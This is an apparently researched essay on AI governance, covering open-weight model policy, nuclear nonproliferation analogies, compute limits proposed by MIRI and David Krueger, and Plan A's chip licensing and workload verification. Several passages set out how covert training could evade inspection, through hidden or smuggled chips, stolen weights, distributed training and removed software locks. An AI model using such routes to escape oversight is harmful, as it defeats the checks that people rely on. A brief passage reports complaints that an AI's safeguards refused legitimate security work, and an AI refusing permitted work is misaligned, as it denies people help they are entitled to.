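By December the United States had no general license requirement for model weights, because the export rule of November 19 had abolished the one in the diffusion rule. The European Union's AI Act exempts many open-weight developers from some paperwork, but developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights.

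American politicians were still arguing about Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, and others wanted to make companies liable for hosting the models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations warned against broad restrictions. Alexander doubts that banning American companies from serving Chinese models would do much. It would raise costs for American businesses that depend on them, while foreign hackers could keep using them.

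### The case for openness

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal calculations, repeat an experiment on the same version, and publish the results without the developer's permission. With a hosted model, they can study only what the company lets them see, and the company may change or withdraw the model before they finish.

Open models also limit what the leading companies can charge, because a business that dislikes its supplier's prices can download an open model and run it on rented chips. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own computers and keep its records on site.

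Open models also help defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that many users considered Fable's safeguards too broad, and a security researcher whose legitimate request Fable refuses can use an open model instead. This is a more modest version of Hotz's argument about good guys with AI.

The argument that downloadable models protect against censorship may be the hardest to answer. If a few companies host every good model, a government can pressure them to block certain subjects or turn away certain people. That pressure doesn't work when people run a model on their own computers.

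### The case for limits

A developer cannot recall a downloadable model, so a mistaken release is permanent. Suppose that testers discover a dangerous ability three months after launch, and that it would be useful to attackers for the first three years. If the model is hosted and the company withdraws it at once, attackers have had the ability for three months. If the model is downloadable, they have it for all 36. Delaying a release, by contrast, is reversible, because a government can always allow it later.

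Attackers may also be faster than defenders. Developers of the web browser Firefox work in public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive the update. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned fixes like these into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Firefox's developers could ship fixes sooner, but a factory or hospital may take months to install an update, and an open model will still be available to attackers then.

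How much a release adds to the danger also depends on what people can already download. If an equally capable model is available, one more may add very little, and withholding it would mostly punish a responsible developer. A limit therefore helps most when it applies to the first open model with a dangerous ability, and it has to bind every developer who could release that model. At present, this would require the United States and China to cooperate.

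Hedlin would rather have the United States develop its own safer open-weight models. This would give users a better choice, but safeguards that users can remove would not be enough. A developer would have to keep the dangerous ability out of the model, for example by omitting certain material from its training data. Even then, someone might add the ability through further training.

Just Security also published an argument that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when open releases spread innovation around the world. That argument was about which country leads in AI. A few months may not matter much for that, but they may matter a great deal for repairing software. Alexander expected open models to match Fable and Mythos within six to twelve months, some time in 2027.

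### Plan A's exchange

Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together, would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. In his essay defending the plan, Alexander stresses that nobody would search computers for existing ones. He calls the ban a real loss of freedom, but thinks the loss may be small. If training a leading model costs $10 billion by then, companies may no longer be willing to give one away.

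In return, developers would have to publish the research behind their models. Any company with as much computing power could then build something comparable. All developers would face the same computing limit, and smaller countries would receive a share of computing power for joining. The plan's forecast for 2035 is about ten companies, in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. A user refused by one company could go to another under a different government.

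This would preserve competition between companies much better than it would preserve individual independence. Someone with a gaming computer can use published weights immediately, but can't do the same with an algorithm that needs $10 billion of training. Customers would still have to send their data to a host, which could refuse to serve them. Published methods, like published weights, can't be recalled. They would help a secret project outside the agreement get more out of its chips, so the plan depends heavily on governments knowing where the chips are.

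Alexander worries that a government might adopt the ban on open weights, which concentrates power, without the duty to publish algorithms, which spreads it. He also doubts that foreign models would protect Americans from censorship, because foreign companies nearly always comply when the United States tells them to block American users. People could get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. Most would not bother, but he notes that open-weight models also mainly serve people with technical skills.

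His worry about half-adoption is plausible because the leading companies would have good reason to support the ban and lobby against compulsory publication. The ban would remove their free competitors, while publication would give away research they had spent billions on. Governments have also found restriction easier so far. The June order and the Chinese registration rule both took effect on the day they were issued, and neither required anyone to publish anything. An agreement could reduce the risk by delaying the ban until developers had begun publishing their research, and by ending the ban if they stopped.

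## Uranium controls and proposals to ban large-scale AI computing

The physics of the atomic bomb has been public for decades, and governments cannot recall it, just as they cannot recall a downloaded AI model. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because a bomb also needs material that is very hard to make. Some people who want to ban large-scale AI computing think governments could control AI chips much as they control this material.

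### Why bomb material is scarce

In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from published sources. They took less than three years, and the laboratory's experts thought the design would probably work. But designing a bomb is a small part of building one. *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window*, a forum post that calls parallel processors "the enriched uranium of AI", puts research at less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's budget. Most of the money went into plants that enriched uranium and made plutonium.

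Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need 3 to 5 percent, and a weapon typically needs about 90 percent. To enrich uranium, a plant turns it into a gas and spins it in centrifuges. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so the gas must pass through a long series of them.

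The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for one bomb. Making that much takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium and roughly 5,000 to 7,000 centrifuges of the first model Iran used, running for a year. The other way to make a bomb uses plutonium, which requires a reactor and a plant to separate it from highly radioactive used fuel.

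The same centrifuges can make fuel or bomb material. Enriching uranium to 4 percent uranium-235 takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 percent. A country with a fuel plant and a stock of enriched uranium could therefore produce enough material for its first bomb much sooner than a country starting with ore. The time needed to produce that material, called breakout time, is how long other governments would have to notice and respond.

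### How inspectors account for it

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire them and has to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the country's records with what they can count, weigh and sample. For each plant they calculate

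M = S + A − R − E

where S is the material at the start of the period, A is what the plant added, R is what it removed, and E is what inspectors find at the end. M is the amount unaccounted for, which should be zero apart from measurement error.

This works very well for fuel rods, because inspectors can count them, but less well for liquids and powders. If a plant separated 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 percent, the error could be 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so ten bombs' worth could go missing without showing up in the accounts.

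The agency therefore also monitors the plants. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite its figures: more than 700 declared facilities, over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

### The nuclear record

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five of these as nuclear-weapon states. The others are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before it joined in 1991. Inspections don't fully explain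 the small number, since many countries had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them or never wanted a bomb.

Countries seeking nuclear weapons found several ways around the controls. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Pakistan used centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a European company's program in the Netherlands, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iraq belonged to the treaty but ran a secret weapons program at undeclared sites that inspectors did not visit. Inspectors discovered the program's scale only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though countries can decline to sign it.

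Iran's case shows how much a strict agreement can achieve and how easily it can end. Under a 2015 deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and gave up nearly all its enriched uranium. It would then have needed about a year, rather than two or three months, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. For months afterward, inspectors could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of the 60 percent uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

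Nuclear controls have probably kept down the number of countries with nuclear weapons and certainly delayed some of them, but they have not stopped every government that was determined to get a bomb. The world has so far survived those failures. Scher and colleagues think it would not survive a similar failure with superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, and write that it "cannot be allowed to happen even once". The nuclear record does not meet that standard, so their proposal is much stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

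### MIRI's limits on chips and training

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published a book in 2025 arguing that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. On the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they support making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They admit this would hamper a few people with interesting projects, but they would rather set the limit too low than find out how large a data center can be before it becomes dangerous.

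MIRI's draft agreement doubles that number to sixteen. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same website, explains that eight was meant to be clearly safe and that sixteen is probably safe for some time yet. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the limit of sixteen and the three limits on training.

| Activity | Limit | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
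| Training a new model | 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in advance |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping AI chips together or in one network | 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

These limits are very low, though the agreement could allow exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The ban on training starts at a tenth of the European Union's threshold, and DeepSeek's V3 model used three times as much computing as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further.

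The limit of 16 H100s applies to memory as well as speed, so it would also affect some people who only want to run a finished model. Kimi K3 needs 18 H100s to hold its weights, so a company running it would have to use a monitored facility. A model that fits on a gaming card would be unaffected.

Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. A large data center could stay where it was, under the same owner, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger building and use it remotely. Factories could keep making AI chips only if inspectors could track every chip from production to installation.

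Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can count them and read their serial numbers. But a secret project would need only a tiny share of them. At 40 percent of full speed, about 7,900 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had computing power equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the project would need about 1/2,800 of the total. Smugglers had taken enough chips to China by then for more than 80 such projects.

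That comparison is somewhat unfair to MIRI's plan, because the American export controls had little money for enforcement and China had no reason to help. Under the agreement, both governments would look for hidden chips, using satellite images, electricity records, sales records and informants. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and those with 10,000 fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The limit of sixteen chips is therefore well below the size inspectors could reliably detect, and it would depend heavily on owners obeying the law.

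### Eight H100s and better algorithms

A limit on chips also gets weaker as training methods improve. Eight H100s, each capable of 10^15 FLOP a second and running at 40 percent of full speed, perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today needs a thousand times as much.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. Threshold erosion then follows the same formula as in the old export limits on computers:

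t = log(1,000) / log(3) ≈ 6.3 years

After a little over six years, someone with eight H100s could train the equivalent of a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today in a year without breaking the chip limit. This does not mean that superintelligence would be possible in six years. If a dangerous model would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, it would be about ten and a half years before someone could train its equivalent on eight H100s in a year.

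The yearly rate is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models in the LLaMA and LLaMA 2 families and estimated gains of four to eight times a year, depending on the family and the method of comparison. Its widest 95 percent interval runs from no gain to a tenfold gain. Its researchers also suspected that the rate might differ between small and large training runs, but they had too little data to test this.

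### Whether small machines gain less

According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training AI models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models, removed well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. At small scale, the tested improvements together made training only about 8 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested still left the total below 100 times.

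Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the missing gain depended on scale. The largest improvement was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all leading language models now use. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level, which takes a larger training run. They extended these trends to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times from all the improvements, or 2.1 times a year.

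The worked example gives very different answers at these rates.

| Gain per year | Where the rate comes from | Time until eight H100s can train today's 10^26 FLOP model in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, very small training runs | More than 16 years |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues, extended to larger runs | 9.3 years |
| 3 times | The rate that Scher and colleagues use | 6.3 years |
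| 8 times | The highest estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.3 years |

The slowest rate doesn't apply to eight H100s, because it comes from training runs of around 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 at full speed could finish in seconds. Eight H100s do 10^23 FLOP in a year, which is more than the scale at which the transformer's advantage becomes very large. Even a home computer a tenth as fast as an H100 would do about 10^21 in a year. The rate of 2.1 times a year is therefore the better guide, and at that rate the problem arrives about three years later.

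That figure is also uncertain. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the estimate for larger runs relies on a long extrapolation. The tests also include no methods from after 2023 and leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. By another estimate, reasoning improves models as much as a tenfold increase in training computing would, which is about two years of progress at a rate of three times a year.

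Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that limits on computing could substantially slow progress in algorithms. If the most valuable improvements look unimpressive at small scale, researchers without large computers may not recognize them. A cap on training would then reduce the yearly algorithmic gains that threaten to make it obsolete, though nobody knows by how much.

### Why MIRI wants to restrict research

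The agreement could lower its chip limit every year to keep up with better algorithms. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall below one H100 in about two and a half years. In less than five, it would have to fall below a tenth of an H100, which is within the range of an ordinary gaming computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and consider such monitoring morally undesirable even if it were possible.

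They therefore want to slow the improvement itself. Their draft would restrict research into much better or cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI and into methods of training across scattered machines. It would also restrict the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Without the chip restrictions, sixteen H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would eventually become an ordinary purchase. An international body would decide which restricted projects to allow under supervision and which to prohibit. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial robots, would remain unrestricted.

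Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". They expect enforcement to be manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Under their proposal, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. In approved training runs above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would check that developers used only methods on an approved list.

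The nearest American precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

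A ban on AI research would be harder to enforce than nuclear secrecy. Few people want to study bomb design in their spare time, and they can't test a bomb at home. A graduate student can test a new training method on a rented chip, and much of the relevant knowledge is already in textbooks. Someone else might rediscover a suppressed method, as with encryption. But companies now spend billions of dollars on this research, and a ban would end most of that spending even if hobbyists ignored it. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the best improvements need large experiments to show their value, hobbyists would make little progress on their own.

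The draft also assumes that existing AI models are not good enough at research to make much difference. Scher and colleagues wrote that this seemed to be true in August 2025, but warned that governments would also have to control inference if models became more capable, and that this would require more intrusive measures. By 2026 Anthropic's models were finding new attacks on ciphers. The agreement would let people keep using models like these, which may also be able to find better ways to train AI.

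The proposed chip limit would also slow illegal further training much less than illegal training of new models. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, using less precise arithmetic at half of full speed, would take two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit for new models. By the same calculation, the same chips would reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training in only 73 days, so someone with a lawful, unmonitored cluster could break that rule with a downloaded model in less than three months. Lowering the chip limit to eight, which Scher and colleagues say may become necessary, would extend this only to about five months.

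### Closing the factories

In April 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger proposed going further by closing the factories that make the most advanced chips and removing the AI chips already in use. Governments would compensate the companies and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand in unaccounted-for chips. An international agreement would let countries check that others were doing the same.

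Krueger offers this as an alternative to two outcomes he considers unacceptable: governments spying on everyone's computers, and terrorists being able to use AI to make biological weapons. If almost nobody has the hardware, governments do not need to watch how people use it. They might have to keep track of people who once worked in the chip industry, but he argues this would be nothing like mass surveillance.

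The buyback has a nuclear precedent. Between 1993 and 2013, the United States bought uranium that Russia had diluted from 500 tonnes of weapons material for use in power stations. Buying back AI chips would be more expensive. At $18,000 for each H100-equivalent, the manufacturer's price in the Supermicro smuggling case, the world's stock at the end of 2025 would cost about $400 billion. Older chips would be cheaper, but the total leaves out the factories and the many chips added since.

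The main advantage of dismantling chips and factories over MIRI's plan is a longer breakout time. Under MIRI's plan, a country that left the agreement could seize the monitored data centers on its territory and start training almost at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and estimate that if the world had dismantled its chips and factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They still prefer monitoring because it lets people continue to benefit from AI. The 2015 Iran deal combined the two approaches by removing most of the centrifuges and inspecting the rest.

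How much Krueger's plan would affect ordinary people depends on which factories would close. He argues that consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much lately. But TSMC makes advanced chips for phones and laptops as well as for AI, so closing its best factories would reduce the supply of all three. Scher and colleagues point out that current AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips, partly by their large high-bandwidth memory. A government could therefore ban AI chips and leave the factories open, though it would then need inspectors inside them.

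Krueger warns that his plan becomes less effective with delay. More countries will learn to make advanced chips, and more chips will be in circulation, so a buyback will miss more of them. Open-weight models will also be more capable by then, and better algorithms will make each missed chip more useful. His plan would stop the development of more powerful hardware but, unlike MIRI's, would not ban research into algorithms. The worked example would therefore still apply to the gaming computers that remain. If algorithms improved threefold annually, then after about ten and a half years a gaming computer that does about 10^21 FLOP a year could train the equivalent of today's 10^26 FLOP model in a year.

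### Two uses or countless uses

David Schneider-Joseph, who says he played a leading role in advising the American government on AI chip export controls, finds neither plan persuasive. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, he argues that the comparison with uranium fails. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can watch the power station and ignore everyone who uses its electricity. AI chips are general-purpose machines with many legitimate uses. He believes controlling them as strictly as some people propose would intrude on the privacy and freedom of everyone who depends on them.

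A technical solution would have to detect or block only the very dangerous uses and leave nearly all others private. Schneider-Joseph spent many months looking for such a solution and concluded that there probably isn't one. This conclusion resembles Doctorow's argument that nobody can build a computer that runs every program except the frightening ones, but Schneider-Joseph wanted to find a way and supports some export controls and know-your-customer rules.

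He also thinks strict control might backfire and cause a catastrophe. Whoever ran the system would control a very important resource, and might use that power to set up a permanent dictatorship. He considers this especially likely when democracies are already weakening, and thinks the result could be worse than human extinction. He believes this risk is probably significantly greater than the one the controls would prevent. Nobody has measured either risk, so his conclusion depends on judgment as much as MIRI's opposite conclusion does.

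Uranium does differ from computing, but less sharply than he suggests. Like a chip, a centrifuge plant has both peaceful and dangerous uses, and much of the enrichment work is the same for both. Inspectors can tell these uses apart by measuring how enriched the uranium is, but no single measurement shows what a chip is computing.

However, a crude measurement of the speed of the cables between chips would help. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a large model have to exchange much more data than chips that run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables, which would let a data center run finished models but make it hard to train new ones. They could check the cables without reading anyone's messages, much as nuclear inspectors check a power station without visiting the homes it supplies.

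Restricting fast connections would also affect the computers that run weather forecasts and many other scientific simulations, so their operators would have to accept closer inspection. The restriction would not stop people from using a finished model for something dangerous. A new training method might also need less communication between machines, which is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research on training across scattered machines.

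### Would ordinary computers be affected?

Supporters of the bans reply that Schneider-Joseph's objection exaggerates how many people the bans would affect. MIRI chose its limits to exclude most household and personal use. Few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, and a few old game consoles would not reach the limit. Chips in different places count as one cluster only if they are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, well above ordinary home internet speeds, or if people link them to work on a task together. The limit is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, so it would affect some researchers. A phone, a laptop or a single gaming computer would remain legal and unmonitored.

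This is a good answer, at least for the first years, to the claim that the government would have to watch every computer. It is a weaker answer for businesses and scientists, because the draft covers every supercomputer, as well as computers that do no AI work but have chips that could be set up for it.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that authoritarian governments could misuse the agreement's powers to track researchers and monitor training. But they expect that without an agreement, a private company will build superintelligence and one to ten people will control it. If the superintelligence obeyed them, those people would have more power than any inspector. Someone who does not expect superintelligence soon has much less reason to accept the risk of government misuse.

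Who would hold power under the agreement therefore matters. The treaty draft on the book's website has a 15-member council that decides most matters by majority vote. In the November 2025 version, the council begins with only the United States and China, and each can veto any decision. The veto makes it hard for either government to turn the system against the other, but gives people in other countries little protection from both. The head of the technical body could immediately lower the limits on chips and training for up to thirty days if he or she saw a security risk. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards such as transparency and narrowly defined powers, but do not work them out in detail.

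Some countries might refuse to join, as India, Pakistan and Israel did with the nuclear treaty. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud services could still deter or detect a project elsewhere. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or limited military strikes on the project's data center. Governments have attacked nuclear sites in the past. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but some historians argue that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin the larger secret program that inspectors later missed.

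The promise to leave ordinary computers alone would last only as long as the research restrictions worked. If they failed, governments would have to either let people train dangerous models at home or monitor home computers. Even if they worked, researchers would lose the freedom to study, teach and publish some of the most useful ideas in their field.

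## Plan A: licensing and inspecting AI chips

MIRI and David Krueger want governments to stop companies from training more powerful AI. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, would let training continue slowly and under inspection. Its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, explains how to delay it.

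*AI 2040* is a year-by-year story about what would happen through 2040 if the United States and China adopted a set of policies called Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his five co-authors recommend the plan but don't predict that governments will follow it. They wrote a story because they think most AI proposals turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. Scott Alexander is not listed as an author, but he wrote a small part of the text, so his defenses of the plan are not independent.

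### The terms

In the story, the two governments make their deal in 2029. Both are alarmed at how fast AI is improving, but neither will slow down alone. Because they don't trust each other, the deal has to work even if each side cheats as much as it can. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the main rules:

1. Factories that make AI chips register with the government and admit inspectors.
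2. Companies that buy the chips do the same, and need permission to resell them.
3. Data centers that house the chips register, admit inspectors and protect themselves well against hackers.
4. Data centers that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of each training run, and prove that they are running the code they say they are.
5. Each chip eventually carries cryptographic software that lets either government halt its work at any time. Until engineers have developed this, the data centers use cruder off switches.

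The two governments would then raise a shared limit on how capable AI may become. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that they would advance AI quickly in the early 2030s and pause in the middle of the decade, when it matched the best human experts. Companies would use these systems in guarded data centers to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people want. In the story, they solve it well enough to build superintelligence in 2040.

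### Checking what a chip runs

Counting the chips in a data center doesn't show what they are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, found that governments could probably verify compliance with rules for AI data centers within a few years, with a serious effort. Under one scheme, data centers would install small devices built only for verification, and two countries would set up a separate data center they both trusted, which would run the checks without revealing private data.

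In a typical check, the operator would first declare which program it was running. A device called a network tap would copy some of the data passing through the cables. The trusted data center would run the declared program on the same input and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences between chips.

Inspectors would not have to check everything. If a share f of the work is undeclared and they check k randomly chosen pieces, the chance that they miss all of it is

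(1 − f)^k

If 1 percent of the work is undeclared and inspectors check 500 pieces, the chance that they find none of the undeclared work is less than 1 percent. This assumes that the operator can't send its secret work around the tap or influence which pieces the inspectors choose.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that tapping the connections between a data center and the outside world would add less than 0.01 percent to the data center's cost. Tapping the much faster connections inside it would add 0.2 to 1.5 percent, even with random sampling. The owner of a $10 billion data center could easily afford this, paying under $1 million to tap the outside connections and $20 million to $150 million to tap the inside ones.

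The verification equipment isn't ready yet. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, wrote on December 1 in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Verification tools would let them turn back on. Alexander, who has recommended grants to groups developing the technology, thinks getting it ready would take one to two years.

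### The missing 1.5 percent

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Most are in data centers that use power stations' worth of electricity. Inspectors would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

This figure looks optimistic for China because sales records for smuggled chips lead inspectors to the wrong place. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Even if inspectors found every other chip in the country, they would have to find more than 95 percent of the smuggled ones to account for 98.5 percent of the total. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports a higher estimate of smuggling.

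*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify three routes these chips take into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Inspectors could use the same records to trace some of the chips. The chips smuggled so far will also matter less by 2029. If China's computing power tripled every year, they would make up about 1 percent of it after three years. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how well governments track the chips that companies sell between now and the deal.

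A secret project could use the missing chips to train a large model. China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, and 1.5 percent of that is 30,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of full speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months. The number of hidden chips would probably be much larger by 2029. The plan relies on the secret project being too slow to reach superintelligence before the legal projects have made superintelligence safe, and it doesn't assume that inspectors would prevent secret training.

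The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, gives the project's best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power would make this process six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If every further tenfold cut has the same effect, a project with 1/c of the computing power is slower by a factor of

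6^(log₁₀ c)

For a project with 1.5 percent of the chips, c is about 67 and the factor is about 26. An intelligence explosion that would take a year with all the chips would take this project about 26 years. The ends of the interval give 10 and 44 years. That roughly agrees with Alexander's report that the hidden chips would need more than a decade.

The estimate leaves out several advantages a secret project might have. The project could steal the weights of a legal model, train its own model on a legal model's answers, and read the research that Plan A requires everyone else to publish. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, says his team disagreed about covert projects and is still very uncertain about them.

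The agreement might also collapse. Alexander points out that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the 2015 Iran deal lasted barely two years. Better chips and training methods would weaken the AI agreement even if nobody withdrew. Once a computer of the size a university might own could train a dangerous model, neither government could be confident that the other wasn't hiding such a computer. Alexander therefore wants the world to get what it needs from the agreement within a decade or two.

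That is hard to reconcile with the plan's answer to slow progress on alignment. Summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox explain that the pause could last indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment. But work on the secret projects would continue during the pause, so the inspectors' job would get harder every year.

### Phones and home computers

Under Plan A, nobody would need a license for a phone or laptop. According to Alexander, the project estimates that training one leading model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. That is hundreds of millions of devices. He thinks the Chinese government might just be able to enlist that many, but not in secret.

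The main obstacle to training a model over scattered machines is communication. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would take about 44 hours to send that much data, while a 400-gigabit connection in a data center would take 40 seconds. If the training run required ten thousand such exchanges, the home connection would take 50 years. Researchers have found ways to send less data, less often. Still, Alexander writes that the largest successful training run over scattered machines reached only about 0.1 percent of the leading scale, and even that run used AI chips.

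The plan would restrict consumer hardware only if its production was on track to reach about twice the current level. At present growth rates that would happen in the mid-2030s, but it could happen much sooner if AI made the economy grow very quickly. Governments could then limit total production and issue permits that manufacturers could trade. They could also require chips that can't be used to train AI, and exempt those from the limit.

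Alexander compares the permits to a temporary tax, but the tax might be very large. Suppose a booming economy made people want ten times as many computers as the limit allowed, and that doubling the price halved the number they bought. The price would then have to rise tenfold. Consumers would not need a license, but many could not afford a computer until the altered chips arrived.

A limit based on production also does not account for better training methods. If training became three times as efficient every year, a model that now requires 5 percent of the world's phones and computers would require about 0.06 percent after four years. That is a few million machines, and criminals have secretly controlled networks of hijacked computers that large. The threshold of twice current production is therefore safe only if the agreement also slows research into training methods, which Plan A tries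 to do.

### Can a chip be good at graphics and bad at AI?

Altered chips would have to run games and ordinary programs well but train AI badly. Graphics and AI both depend on matrix arithmetic, but AI uses much larger matrices. To turn or move an object on the screen, a graphics chip multiplies the position of each corner by a four-by-four matrix. A language model multiplies matrices with thousands of rows and columns.

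The difference in size matters because a chip can calculate much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. By the standard method, multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² input numbers, or n operations for each number. The chip therefore does four operations for each number it fetches when n = 4, and 4,096 when n = 4,096. AI chips have special circuits that take advantage of this reuse, and a designer could leave those circuits out of a gaming chip.

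Players would notice if the circuits were removed, because many games now use AI. Nvidia's DLSS software, for example, draws a game at low resolution and uses a neural network to fill in the detail. Training would also still be possible without the circuits, since a chip can split a large matrix into small blocks and multiply those. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the current boom in neural networks, on two gaming cards that had no such circuits.

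Limiting memory and connections would probably do less harm to games. A game runs on one card and needs only moderate memory, while a large training run needs many chips that exchange data quickly. Nvidia left the fast connector between cards out of its RTX 4090. But buyers can alter the hardware, and workshops in China have doubled the card's memory to 48 gigabytes.

In 2025, Nvidia made a card for China, the RTX 5090 D, that ran games about as well as the ordinary 5090 but had an advertised AI speed 29 percent lower. The reduction helped it meet an export limit but was far too small to keep the card from training AI.

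Software locks can impose larger reductions, but people remove them. In February 2021 Nvidia released a gaming card that was supposed to detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run at half speed. The next month, Nvidia accidentally published a driver that turned the limit off. By May 2022 a mining company had released software that removed the limit from most of the affected cards. Doctorow had said this kind of lock would fail, though it did slow some miners for more than a year.

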